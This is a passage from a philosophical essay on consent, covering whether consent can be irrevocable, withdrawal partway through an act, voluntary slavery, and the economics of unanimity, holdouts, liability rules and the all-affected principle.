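The fourth premise seems doubtful, at least for some people. Jessica predicted her own fear rather well. A woman who has made the same jump thirty times, and each time panicked and was glad of the push, knows about as much about her future self as anyone could. The third premise also requires far more knowledge than Millum and Bromwich do for ordinary consent. Sun concedes that, on this argument, irrevocable consent fails only because the person lacks information, not because it is irrevocable.

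Sun's second argument uses the idea of bodily integrity and doesn't depend on what Jessica knew. Sun takes the idea from the legal scholars Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall, who describe the body as the point where a person's subjective experience meets the rest of the world.

1. We have the power to consent partly to protect our autonomy and partly to protect our bodily integrity.
2. Autonomy gives priority to what a person endorses when she is calm, but bodily integrity concerns how she experiences her body at the moment.
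3. So a person who is too frightened to decide autonomously can still protect her bodily integrity by saying no.
4. Nobody has the authority to deny her future self the ability to protect its bodily integrity.
5. Irrevocable consent would deny her future self that ability.
6. Therefore, nobody can give irrevocable consent.

Sun supports the first three premises with the case of a woman who tells her family that if she ever becomes suicidal, she wants them to get her into hospital, even against her will. She later has a breakdown and begs them not to. They commit her anyway, and Sun thinks they are right to. But they feel terrible, and she thinks that what they feel is guilt, and that it is appropriate. If consent protected only autonomy, the woman's pleas would be little more than noise, and her family would have nothing to feel guilty about. (This evidence is not very strong. Refusing money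 to a desperate friend who will gamble it away feels terrible too, and it doesn't touch his body.)

For the fourth premise, she uses a story of Derek Parfit's. A young socialist nobleman expects to inherit a fortune and grow conservative with age. He signs a document giving the money to the peasants, lets only his wife revoke it, and makes her promise never to do so, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. If the young man had had full authority over his later self, his wife would have no dilemma. But she does seem to have one, which suggests his authority was limited.

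The fourth premise is too strong as it stands. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic makes herself unable to protect her body for several hours, and surgeons rely on such consent every day. Sun could reply that an unconscious patient isn't objecting, so no one is ignoring her. The premise would then be that nobody can authorise others in advance to ignore her objections to what they do to her body. That is more plausible but very close to the conclusion, so most of the support for the conclusion has to come from the cases.

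### Odysseus and the surgeon

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, agrees that consent is normally revocable but asks why, since promises are not. If Alfred promises to help a friend move house, he can't get out of it by saying he takes it back. But if he asks the friend to pierce his ear and then loses his nerve, the friend may not do it, even if the friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and regains it afterwards.

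Dougherty thinks autonomy doesn't explain the difference. Alfred's decision to have the piercing was also his own, and a man who sticks to an earlier decision still governs himself. Treating each stage of a life as a separate agent who has to consent for itself doesn't help either, because a tattooist would then need permission from the customer's older self, and people couldn't make a promise that still bound them the next week.

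Dougherty instead compares two rules for cases where a person consents and later objects. Under "Initial Consent" the consent still holds, while under "Present Dissent" the objection overrides it. The rules are more similar than they seem, because people living under Initial Consent could consent on condition that they don't change their minds. Under Present Dissent, they could promise not to back out, or agree to a penalty if they do, such as mowing an enemy's lawn for a year.

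Dougherty thinks Present Dissent leads to less serious mistakes than Initial Consent does. Suppose Antonio, deeply in love, tells his boyfriend that he may enter his home whenever he likes, and then they become bitter enemies. Under Initial Consent, the ex-boyfriend may still enter. Under Present Dissent, the typical mistake is that someone loses his nerve and misses an operation he needed, which Dougherty thinks is rare. He doesn't find this comparison decisive.

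His other reason is that present dissent is easier to recognise. Suppose Maria invites Daniel home from a bar for sex but has changed her mind by the time they arrive. Under Present Dissent, her saying so settles the matter. Under Initial Consent, the answer depends on whether her invitation was conditional, and both of them have to remember what she said over drinks. If Daniel went ahead, he could tell a court that he had reasonably taken the invitation to be unconditional.

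This explanation applies best to creatures like us, who forget conversations and often revise their plans, and would apply less well to agents who kept a perfect record of what they had agreed to. Dougherty acknowledges that it also works only if combined with a broader moral theory on which people ought to follow rules that serve their interests.

Dougherty limits Present Dissent to dissent that is "well-formed", meaning that the person is in a suitable state of mind. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them. If their song drives him insane, his demand to be untied doesn't cancel his earlier consent. Dougherty adds the case of a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, overwhelmed by pain and fear, asks the surgeon to stop. He finds it plausible that the surgeon may carry on.

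There are good reasons for this exception. People sometimes know they are about to become unreasonable, and they ask others for help because they can't trust themselves. If Odysseus can revoke his consent while mad, he has no way to hear the song and survive. His friends would have to put what he wants during a few minutes of madness above his settled wishes.

Dougherty also discusses a variant by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which the song of the "Subtle Sirens" changes what Odysseus cares about instead of driving him mad. He calmly and rationally prefers listening to it over going home to his wife and son. Dougherty thinks the crew must now untie him, since otherwise they are holding a rational man against his will. Most people he has asked disagree. At one philosophy conference, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up. Dougherty calls the change temporary, while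 Sun retells it as permanent. This may affect people's intuitions, because if the change is permanent, Odysseus will never return to his old values and thank his crew.

Sun thinks that the surgeon who carries on violates his patient. (Dougherty discounts the patient's fear because the patient's mind is disturbed, not, as Sun says, because the fear has an "alien cause". He uses that phrase about the Subtle Sirens, whose victim he would untie.) Sun's best counterexample is a woman who agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to go through with it. If her partner continues, he rapes her. His act seems worse the more out of her mind with fear she is, but on Dougherty's principle her fear might be a reason to disregard her refusal.

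Sun accepts that fear can make consent invalid. She thinks it doesn't invalidate a revocation because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. In Clayton's position, the possibilities are:

| | Clayton pushes | Clayton doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica has revoked her consent | He seriously wrongs her | He respects her refusal |
| Her earlier consent still stands | He does what she asked | She misses the jump, but he hasn't violated her |

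If Clayton is unsure which row he is in, he should not push. So a yes has to meet a much higher standard than a no.

Dougherty's own argument about evidence supports Sun here. Dougherty prefers Present Dissent because it leaves Daniel little room for a mistake or an excuse. But if only well-formed dissent counts, Daniel can say that Maria was too drunk or upset to know what she wanted. The surgeon's judgment is also suspect, since he wants to finish. An agent dealing with a very different kind of mind would have even more trouble telling whether that mind was sound.

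A consent rule can treat every clear no as withdrawing consent and still allow most of what Dougherty wants. If stopping would kill the surgical patient, the surgeon may be able to rely on an exception for emergencies, without claiming that the screaming patient still consents. If the operation is to straighten his nose, the surgeon has to stop. Sun would accept something like this, since she thinks it can be right to stop a suicide attempt or to treat a young child who resists. The crew have a further reason to keep Odysseus tied up, because he would wreck the ship with them on it.

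The drawback is that Jessica can't arrange to have someone push her. Sun replies that Jessica really wanted to jump, not to be pushed. That seems right about Jessica, but a man with a needle phobia who asks a nurse to hold his arm still and ignore his protests really does just want the vaccination. Perhaps he and the nurse could agree that only the word "red" means stop. He could then shout "no" as much as he likes and still be able to end the procedure. But if he forgets the word and fights her off in terror, the nurse should probably stop anyway.

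The same conflict arises more slowly in dementia. Suppose a woman signs an advance directive, a document giving instructions for her future treatment, refusing life-saving care. Once she has dementia, she wants the care. Sun thinks it would be wrong to let her die. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) argues that in most cases the directive should take priority over the later wish, particularly when the patient can no longer form wishes about which of her own desires should move her. *Persons, Authority, and Advance Directives* (2026) argues that respect for autonomy gives such directives little support, because self-governance requires psychological unity. Like Sun, it distinguishes a person's authority over her body from her autonomy.

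But Persad (2019) argues in *Authority Without Identity* that the person who existed before dementia acquired rights over her body by living in it, and that these rights can sometimes override the claims of the person who lives in it now. If Persad is right, Sun needs a further argument that the present self's claims come first.

### Consent given afterwards

Jessica was glad that Clayton had pushed her, and he might have expected her to be. Chwang argues in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) that consent given after an act can make it permissible, just as earlier consent can. On his view, to consent is to have or express the attitude of not minding, which includes giving up any demand for compensation. A person can have this attitude before or after the act.

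Chwang distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had crawled into the bag. You may be glad that he did it and still want him to pay for the bag. So even on Chwang's view, Jessica's gladness doesn't prove that she consented. She would also have to not mind what Clayton did.

One objection is that the later consent might never come. A man you pull back from an unsafe bridge could be struck by lightning before he can say he doesn't mind. Chwang replies that evidence of earlier consent can also be misleading, for instance if someone tricks a surgeon into believing a patient said yes. He argues that if reasonable belief is enough in one case, it should be enough in the other.

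Sun replies with the case of a patient who agrees to surgery to repair his broken nose but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, reshapes the nose anyway. The patient wakes up and loves his new nose, but Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. In another version, the patient is angry for years and then stops minding, and it is hard to believe that the surgeon's act became permissible when the patient's anger faded.

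In Hohfeld's terms, the patient has a claim that the surgeon not reshape his nose and, once the surgeon does so, a claim to compensation. He can waive the second claim by not minding afterwards, but by then it is too late to waive the first. Chwang himself says that if permissibility depends on reasonable expectations, the surgeon's authority strictly comes from the expectation of consent, not from the consent. A consent rule that let people rely on expected consent would let them act on forecasts of each other's attitudes, as would a rule that accepted hypothetical consent.

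However, Chwang doesn't think later consent always overrides an earlier refusal. He imagines a seducer who ignores women's refusals because he expects them not to mind afterwards. Chwang grants that this is rape, but attributes this to the special importance of refusal in sex, where it often outweighs consent given at another time. Refusal may well have the same importance for bodily intrusions like Clayton's push.

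### Stopping halfway

Sun's asymmetry works because doing nothing is usually safe. But halfway through an act, stopping may be the most dangerous option.

Suppose a boat owner takes a passenger ten miles out to sea and then tells him to get off. If the revocation takes full effect at once, the passenger has a duty to leave that he can fulfil only by drowning. It would be seriously wrong for the owner to throw him overboard. Dougherty mentions that landlords have to give tenants reasonable notice, and the same idea applies here. The owner can end the passenger's permission to be on the boat, but not before the passenger has had a chance to leave safely. Until then he may stay aboard, but he may not insist on finishing the trip or take the owner's food or drink.

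If the passenger has done nothing wrong, the owner should probably pay for the detour to the nearest harbour, because he brought the passenger out to sea knowing that he would depend on the boat to get back. If the passenger has been smashing the windows, the passenger should pay. The owner doesn't owe the passenger anything for a spoiled holiday unless the passenger bought a ticket or the owner promised him the trip. Otherwise the passenger had only a permission, and losing a permission gives him no claim to what he hoped to do with it.

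A surgeon has a harder problem if a patient under local anaesthetic tells him to stop just after he has opened her abdomen. He must not go on with the operation. But if he leaves, she may die, and if he closes the wound, he has to push a needle through her skin many more times. In *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada held that doctors must stop when a patient withdraws consent during a procedure, unless stopping would threaten her life or cause immediate and serious problems for her health.

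Usually the patient will consent to the surgeon closing the wound, and he can rely on that consent. If she refuses stitches too, only an exception can make them permissible. Yet she could have refused the whole operation beforehand, even if she would have died without it, so it is puzzling that she should lose the power to refuse once he has started. One explanation is that she would now die of a cut the surgeon made. Another is that he has no time to find out whether she understands what she is refusing.

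When someone withdraws consent, the other party may do only what is needed to end the interaction safely. A tattooist may wipe and bandage the arm. During sex, stopping is itself safe, so the partner has to stop immediately. This adds a little content to the consent rule, because people have to agree on what counts as a safe ending, but they can do so without agreeing on much more than that drowning and bleeding to death are bad.

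Who bears the cost of reliance should also depend on whether the consent concerns someone's body. A hospital loses money if a patient walks out of the operating theatre. She might owe the hospital for work it has already done, but it shouldn't charge her for the time it loses when she changes her mind, because fear of the bill might stop her from protecting her own body.

### Gifts, contracts and slavery

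A person can ask for a book back if she lent it to you, but not if she gave it to you. Sun mentions gifts as a case of irrevocable consent that seems unproblematic. In Hohfeld's terms, a lender keeps her claim to the book and gives you a privilege of using it, which she can end. A giver transfers the claim, so afterwards she has no more say over the book than any stranger.

Contracts about property can bind in the same way. Chwang imagines agreeing to sell his Beatles records and changing his mind the next day. He thinks this change of mind deserves less protection than one about sex. Dougherty thinks binding agreements make most sense when the other party relies heavily on them and the consenter loses little by keeping them. For example, a tenant who has moved his family into a house relies heavily on the lease, and the landlord can usually live somewhere else. When flexibility matters more,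 as it does in agreements about a person's body, consent should stay revocable.

People can promise not to revoke their consent. If Alfred promises his friend that he will go through with the piercing and then refuses, he breaks his word, and he may owe an apology or have to mow that lawn. But Dougherty holds that the friend is still not permitted to pierce his ear. The promise gives Alfred a duty, but it doesn't give the friend permission to use force.

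Some promises of this kind may be wrong to rely on at all. Heir (2025) discusses promises of sex, which seem objectionable because sex requires consent at the time. He extends the reasoning to promises to donate an organ, but notes that people may find these less objectionable because there are moral reasons to donate. Sun cites the philosopher Hallie Liberto's view that a sexual promise does create an obligation, but the person who receives the promise has a duty to release the promisor from it.

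Voluntary slavery is the extreme case of consent that can't be withdrawn. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that we let people dispose of their own lives out of respect for their freedom, and that a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that freedom, so the reason for respecting his choices doesn't extend to this one. Nozick disagreed, and thought a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, or to commit himself permanently never to do it.

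The would-be slave's agreement can be understood in three ways. If he gives the master permission to command and beat him, he can withdraw it the next morning, so he is not a slave. If he promises to obey, he may do wrong by leaving, but on Dougherty's view the promise doesn't permit the master to drag him back. This leaves open whether others may enforce such promises. He loses the power to withdraw only if he transfers the claims over his body to the master, as one gives away a book. Nozick's position seems to need this third reading.

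Defenders of Nozick can point out that full control over something normally includes the power to give it up. They can add that Mill's argument may rule out too much, since a man who has himself sterilised also gives up a freedom for good. But he remains free in everything else, and nobody has to ignore his protests to keep him sterile, whereas a master has to ignore a slave's protests every day. Sun's argument explains why selling one's body differs from selling a book, since the seller can walk away from the book but still feels whatever the master does to his body.

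The case also matters for a rule between agents of very unequal power. Kumar worried that a strong enough agent can get almost any answer from a weaker one by choosing the setting. If the weaker agent can always revoke its consent, the stronger one has to keep getting the same answer as circumstances change, but if consent can be permanent, the stronger agent needs to get it only once, and the rule then gives the weaker agent no protection from it. Anyone who wants the rule to prevent harm therefore has a strong reason to side with Mill, even though this limits what people may do with their own claims.

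### Two rules in practice

Research ethics gives participants a right to withdraw from a study at any time without penalty. Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a similar right over personal data that an organisation uses with their consent, and requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Sun goes further and sets a lower standard for revoking consent than for giving it.

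| | Research participant's right to withdraw | Article 7(3) |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can stop | Further participation in the study | Further use of her data on the basis of her consent |
| What she has to do | Say that she wants to stop, without having to give a reason | Withdraw, by a means as easy as the one she used to consent |
| What stays untouched | Procedures already carried out and results already published | The lawfulness of what the organisation did before she withdrew |

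Neither rule makes past acts wrong retroactively. Article 7(3) also does not affect uses of the data that have a legal basis other than consent, such as a legal obligation to keep records, so a company with such a basis may keep using some of the data after the person withdraws consent. A separate article covers deletion and has its own exceptions.

A participant in a study of weekly injections can withdraw by no longer coming. Withdrawal is much less simple for someone who has given a sample to a biobank, because researchers may already have sent parts of it to several laboratories and combined the donor's data with other people's. *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research* (2025), on the rules in the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, raises the question in its subtitle of whether withdrawal is "a weak right wrapped in empty promises". The problem is worse for stem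 cells. Scientists can multiply a cell line indefinitely, send it around the world and turn it into many other products, as *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) explains.

*The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples* defends this right on grounds of autonomy, privacy, personal integrity and trust in research, but concludes that participants should sometimes be allowed to waive it. Waiving it makes consent irrevocable, which Sun rejects for high-stakes acts on a person's body. Irrevocable consent may be acceptable here because a frozen sample is no longer part of anyone's body, and the donor feels nothing when a researcher thaws it. But the sample still contains her genetic information, so she may have reasons to object that the former owner of a book would not have.

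## When everyone affected has a veto

A tattooist needs only one person's consent, but a factory owner whose smoke will drift over a town needs every resident's, assuming the smoke is heavy enough to require consent. Each resident then has a veto, which is the power of one affected agent to stop an act by withholding consent.

Suppose each resident has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* of them agree is 0.99ⁿ, which falls quickly as the town grows:

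| People affected | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | Less than 1 in 10⁴³ |

For the owner to have an even chance of getting all 1,000 residents to agree, each of them would have to be about 99.93% likely to agree. If he needed only 98% of them, he would succeed more than 99% of the time.

People who read the same safety report tend to accept or refuse together, so unanimity is more likely than the table shows. But agents with different values have fewer reasons to give the same answer.

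### Holdouts

Some people refuse consent because they hope to be paid more. Suppose a project is worth 100 to its builder and costs each of ten neighbours 5, leaving a gain of 50 to share. If the builder pays each neighbour 8, he keeps 20 and each of them comes out 3 ahead. But if each holds out for 20, he would have to pay 200, which is more than the project is worth to him, so he abandons it and all eleven miss out on the gain.

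Neighbours can have a reason to hold out without being foolish or spiteful. Once nine of them have settled for 5 each, the builder has 55 left and the tenth can ask for almost all of it, so every neighbour would like to be the last to sign.

A consent rule allows this behaviour. If a neighbour demands 20 when he would gladly accept 5, he is threatening only to keep what is already his, so judged by what each person is entitled to, he is making an offer rather than a threat. He also doesn't have to give his reasons, and the builder may not be able to tell him from a neighbour who really would suffer that much.

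In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe each voter under a unanimity rule as having a monopoly of an essential resource, his own consent (chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions"). They expect the rewards to go to whoever seems most stubborn and unreasonable. If the builder needed only eight of the ten neighbours, he could turn to someone else when one of them asked for too much. Buchanan and Tullock also give the example of towns that allow an exception to their zoning rules unless 20% of the nearby owners protest (chapter "The Costs of Decision-Making"). Getting 80% to go along is much easier than getting 100%, partly because no single owner is indispensable.

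### Being overruled and reaching agreement

Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing how many members of a group must agree before the group may act. She weighs external costs against decision-making costs. External costs are those that other people's decisions impose on her. They are highest if any single member can act for the group, for instance by ordering repairs to his own street at everyone's expense. They fall to zero if everyone must agree, because she can then block any decision that would hurt her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the value lost when bargains never happen. They rise slowly at first and then very steeply as the rule approaches unanimity.

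She should choose the number that makes the sum of the two costs smallest. With invented figures for a group of 100, her choice might look like this:

| Members who must agree | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 51 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 80 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 95 | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Here she would pick 80. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about a bare majority and thought the best number depends on what is at stake. If the group could take away her property or other rights, she would want near-unanimity. If it only wanted to clear ponds where mosquitoes breed, she could accept a much lower number.

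These are disadvantages that one person expects for herself. They may explain why she would give up her veto, but they don't show that other people are allowed to ignore it if she hasn't given it up.

### Why a mediator cannot solve the problem

One might hope that a skilled mediator could get ten thousand people to state their true costs and then share out the gains. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that under fairly mild conditions this is impossible. They considered a yes-or-no decision to which everybody must agree. It might concern a public good, which is something that everyone in a group gets if anyone does, such as clean air. Their result, together with later restatements of it, relies on these assumptions:

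1. Everyone has a veto, so each person must expect to do at least as well under the agreement as if nothing changed.
2. Only the person herself knows how much she would gain or lose.
3. These gains and losses are independent, so one person's tell you nothing about another's.
4. People can pay each other, but the money has to come from the project or the group.
5. The project's total cost grows in proportion to the number of people.

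The theorem is that, whatever bargaining procedure they use, the probability that they agree to a worthwhile project goes to zero as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everybody knows that the project is worthwhile and the probability still goes to zero.

Suppose a factory would earn its owner 7 for each resident of the town. Each resident is equally likely to lose 0 or 10 from the smoke, and only she knows which. The average loss is 5, so in a large town the factory is almost certainly worth opening. The owner has to pay each resident who minds the smoke at least 10 for her consent. But residents who don't mind it can say that they do, and if he pays everyone 10, he loses money.

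He could try to discourage lying by making the factory less likely to open when someone claims to lose 10. Let q₀ be the chance that it opens if a given resident reports a loss of 0, and q₁₀ the chance if she reports 10. A resident who really loses 10 must expect a payment of at least 10q₁₀, or she will use her veto. A resident who loses nothing must expect at least as much, or she will lie. The owner therefore expects to pay at least 10q₁₀ per resident, and he breaks even only if

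> 7 × (q₀ + q₁₀) / 2 ≥ 10q₁₀

which means that q₀ must be at least 13/7 of q₁₀. One resident's answer has to nearly double the chance that the factory opens. In a hamlet of three people, a single answer can matter that much. In a town of 10,000 it makes almost no difference under any procedure, so the condition can hold only if both chances are close to zero. With these numbers, the factory's chance of opening is at most about 13% with 100 residents and 1.3% with 10,000. (If it earned more than 10 per resident, the owner could simply pay everyone the maximum.)

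Giving the right to the factory instead doesn't help. Neeman (1999) compares the two arrangements in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*. If each resident has a right to clean air, as in the example, residents exaggerate how much they dislike smoke, and the factory can't afford to pay them. If the factory has a right to pollute and the residents have to pay it to stop, they understate how much they dislike smoke and hope others will pay, so in a large town they never raise enough money.

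American oil fields seem to have had this kind of problem. Owners who drill into the same field generally agree that running it as a single unit would be more efficient. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) cites research showing that in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unified.

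The assumption of independence may not hold. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, points out that when scientists discover that a chemical damages the ozone layer, many people change their minds about it at once. A mediator who has heard everyone else's answer can then guess the last person's cost more accurately than anyone could in advance. Pesendorfer shows that when costs are correlated like this, large groups can reach the efficient decision after all.

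But his solution is hard to imagine in a real town. In the version that is cheapest for the factory, residents who report a high cost receive money only if every other resident reports a high cost too. They accept because the payment would be enormous, although it almost never comes. This works only if residents care solely about the average payout, and most people would not accept years of smoke for a tiny chance of a fortune. The correlation also has to extend across the whole population. Lehrer and Neeman found that voluntary bargaining still fails in large groups if people's views are correlated only with those of their neighbours and the procedure treats everyone anonymously.

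The failure doesn't depend on the builder's attitude to risk either. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a firm that plans for the worst case instead of relying on one estimate of what people want. As the group grows, even this firm has a good chance of providing the public good only when nearly everyone values it highly.

Neeman proposes dividing the right. The factory may produce up to some level without asking, and each resident may forbid anything above it. A resident then no longer knows whether to exaggerate her dislike of smoke or play it down, so she has more reason to tell the truth. For some towns no level works perfectly, and Neeman suggests an arbitrator with the power to coerce people slightly. Even where the proposal works, somebody other than the residents has to choose the level, and residents lose their veto over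 pollution below it.

### Paying instead of asking

A more familiar solution is to let people act without consent if they pay for the damage. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers the standard terms for this choice. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something you are entitled to has to buy it at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it if they pay a price that someone else, usually a court, sets. A property rule protects your house against a private buyer, while a liability rule protects it against a government that wants the land for a road. A consent rule is a property rule for whatever its trigger covers.

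Under a liability rule, the builder pays each of the ten neighbours 5 and starts work, so nobody can hold out. Carol Rose's *The shadow of 'The Cathedral'* (1997) reports that Calabresi and Melamed recommended liability rules for when the parties cannot easily find each other or bargain, which fits the factory and the town well.

The court still has to know that each neighbour would lose 5 from the project. If one of them has asthma and would lose 30, a standard payment of 5 leaves her 25 worse off. If the court instead accepts the neighbours' own figures, they will exaggerate again. The court also has to decide what counts as a loss and how large it is, so the rule is no longer minimal in content.

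A rule that requires payment must also specify what the payment is for. In *Property and Half-Torts*, Fennell (2007) argues that lawyers who speak of an "entitlement to pollute" confuse releasing fumes with the damage they do to people's lungs or laundry. A factory might have permission to release fumes and still have to pay for the damage. But if it pays only for damage, a resident who worries about her lungs for ten years and stays healthy gets nothing, and the factory cannot compensate a resident whom the fumes kill.

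In his chapter on prohibition, compensation and risk, Nozick argued against replacing consent with full compensation everywhere. If anyone could break your arm as long as they compensated you, you would still be afraid, and people whose arms nobody broke would get no compensation for their fear. Full compensation also lets the builder in the example keep the whole gain of 50, whereas the neighbours would probably get a share if they could refuse. Nozick was readier to accept compensation where an act causes no general fear and asking first would be impossible or very expensive.

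He also thought that people who stop someone's ordinary activity for fear of an accident may owe that person compensation. They may forbid an epileptic to drive because he is too dangerous, but if driving is a normal part of life, they have to make up for the disadvantage this causes him, for instance by helping him pay for taxis.

In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a thesis on Nozick's book, Rabinowitz (1978) objects that Nozick treats each risky act as one person endangering another in isolation. In ordinary life, everyone endangers many people and is endangered by many. Rabinowitz prefers public rules that apply to everyone in an area and are made by democratically selected people. That seems more realistic about traffic, but it replaces the individual's consent with a vote.

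Suppose the asthmatic neighbour never agreed to the liability rule. If she had a claim against anyone sending smoke into her house without her permission, the builder has wronged her, and the 5 compensates her for that wrong but doesn't waive her claim. The builder can avoid this conclusion by saying that she only ever had a claim to payment if smoke came in, but then the consent rule never covered smoke.

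### Agreeing on a procedure in advance

The ten neighbours might all sign an agreement that lets any eight of them approve a building project. Two of them later vote against a new workshop and lose. If they signed voluntarily and the agreement covers this kind of project, their consent to the agreement extends to the workshop, so it doesn't wrong them.

Buchanan and Tullock think that people may agree on such a procedure even when they could never agree on a workshop. A neighbour who doesn't know whether she will win or lose future votes has reason to want a procedure that works well on average. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that everybody could unanimously choose to give up unanimity for later decisions. This is probably the most attractive solution for a defender of the consent rule, because all authority still comes from consent.

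But it requires one unanimous vote at the beginning. If each of 1,000 people has a 1% chance of rejecting the procedure, the chance that they all accept it is 0.004%. Buchanan and Tullock admit that they assume unanimity at this first stage, because otherwise people would need a rule for choosing the rule, and so on without end.

They also admit that their argument doesn't apply to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion in which one group already has the advantage. Members of a permanent minority can predict that they will lose, so they have no reason to agree to majority rule, and the dominant group has no selfish reason to give them an equal vote. Diverse agents may well be in this position. If three of them need quiet and seven need noise, everyone knows in advance the result of each vote about noise.

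An eleventh neighbour who moves in later, or a child who grows up there, has not signed anything. One could say, as Locke did, that they consented tacitly by staying, but this argument fails if they can't easily leave. In that case, sending smoke from a workshop into their houses wrongs them just as it would have if nobody had voted.

The people who did sign also can't be held to everything they agreed to, and a prior agreement works much better for regulating chimneys than for deciding what happens to people's bodies. If the argument against irrevocable consent is right, a person who agreed that a majority could decide who gives up a kidney may still refuse when the others choose her.

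### Counting only reasoned objections

Sociocracy is a method of running organisations in which a proposal goes ahead unless somebody has a good argument against it. *The Principle of Consent*, part of Sociocracy 3.0's guide for organisations, recommends asking whether anyone objects instead of whether everyone agrees. An objection is an argument that the proposal would have bad consequences worth avoiding, or that there is a worthwhile way to improve it. Dislike and personal preference don't count. The group examines each argument and usually changes the proposal if the argument is sound.

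The neighbour who wants 20 instead of 5 has no objection of this kind, so he can't stop the project, but a neighbour who shows that the digging will crack her foundations does. The builder might then move the hole, which is better for both of them than a refusal.

But this is consent in a very different sense. A tattoo customer doesn't have to justify saying no, and it would be outrageous if the people in the shop could examine his reasons and overrule him. Under the sociocratic method, they could even agree that his objection was sound and still go ahead with the tattoo, because the guide lets a group leave an objection unresolved if that seems better on balance.

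According to the guide, authority moves from people to arguments, but people still have to decide which arguments are sound. Colleagues can often do this because they want the same organisation to succeed. Moral strangers have no common aim for judging which consequences are bad. If a neighbour objects that the builder will disturb the spirits of the place, the others may call this a mere preference, while she thinks it is the most serious argument anyone has made.

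A person who joins such an organisation and can leave it has agreed to have her objections examined, but an outsider has not. If the group dismisses an outsider's objection and then crosses her boundary, it has waived her claim on her behalf, which it has no power to do under a consent rule.

### A say in place of a veto

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The modern principle requires much less than approval. People might have a vote, a chance to speak at a hearing, or only an assurance that the decision-maker must consider their interests.

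Fung and Gray illustrate the all-affected principle with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a better climate and others get worse storms. If everyone in the world had a veto, he could never start. Under the all-affected principle, people in the countries that lose would have some influence over whether he goes ahead, even though they are not US citizens.

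It is difficult to decide how much influence each person should have. Suppose a project gives 100 people a gain of 1 each and five people a loss of 30 each. With one vote per person, it passes by 100 to 5, even though the losses total 150 and the gains total 100. If votes are proportional to how strongly the project affects each person, it fails by 150 to 100. Fung and Gray call proportional influence the more natural reading of the principle. But it requires measuring how much each person would gain or lose, which again gives people a reason to exaggerate.

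The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best general rule for who should take part in a democracy, but he noticed how far it reaches. A Latin American friend told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections, since the results matter so much to them. The philosopher Robert Goodin goes further and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Under a rule that broad, the baker would get a say in whether a rival may open across the street. If being upset counts as being affected, people would also get a say in their neighbours' private conduct, which is a separate problem.

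Giving people a say doesn't replace getting their consent when they have a claim. If the five people in the example would lose their homes, listening to them carefully before outvoting them doesn't make it permissible to take the homes. The all-affected principle seems more useful where nobody has a claim. The old baker can't forbid the new bakery, but he might still deserve a hearing when the town decides how many shops to license. The principle gives him a say in that decision, which a consent rule triggered by boundary crossings does not, and nobody wrongs him if he loses the vote.

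### Protecting whatever exists

A veto lets people block change, so it favours anyone who benefits from the existing situation. Lehrer and Neeman conclude that in a large group with private information, voluntary bargaining either leaves things almost as they were or becomes coercive. Their argument does not depend on whether the existing situation is fair.

Suppose a few families own all the farmland in a valley because their grandparents drove everyone else out at gunpoint. A plan to give each household a plot needs these families' consent, because the land is now their property, and they refuse. The other households also have a veto, but they own little that anyone needs permission to use.

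Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity reduces external costs to zero is misleading here, because it is true only of the costs of what the group decides to do. A landless labourer in the valley still bears the costs of the group's inaction, which his veto can't reduce.

They make a similar assumption about pollution. They argue that if a factory's smoke costs the residents more than cleaning it up would cost the owners, the residents can pay for a filter, and everyone will agree. If no such payment is possible even when bargaining is free, they conclude that there is no real problem. But a poor resident might demand 1,000 to accept the smoke and be able to pay only 50 to stop it. If the factory already has the right to pollute, the test counts only her 50. Calabresi and Melamed point out that an entitlement makes its holder richer, so the amount of noise two neighbours end up with may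 depend on whether the law first gave one of them the right to make noise or the other the right to silence.

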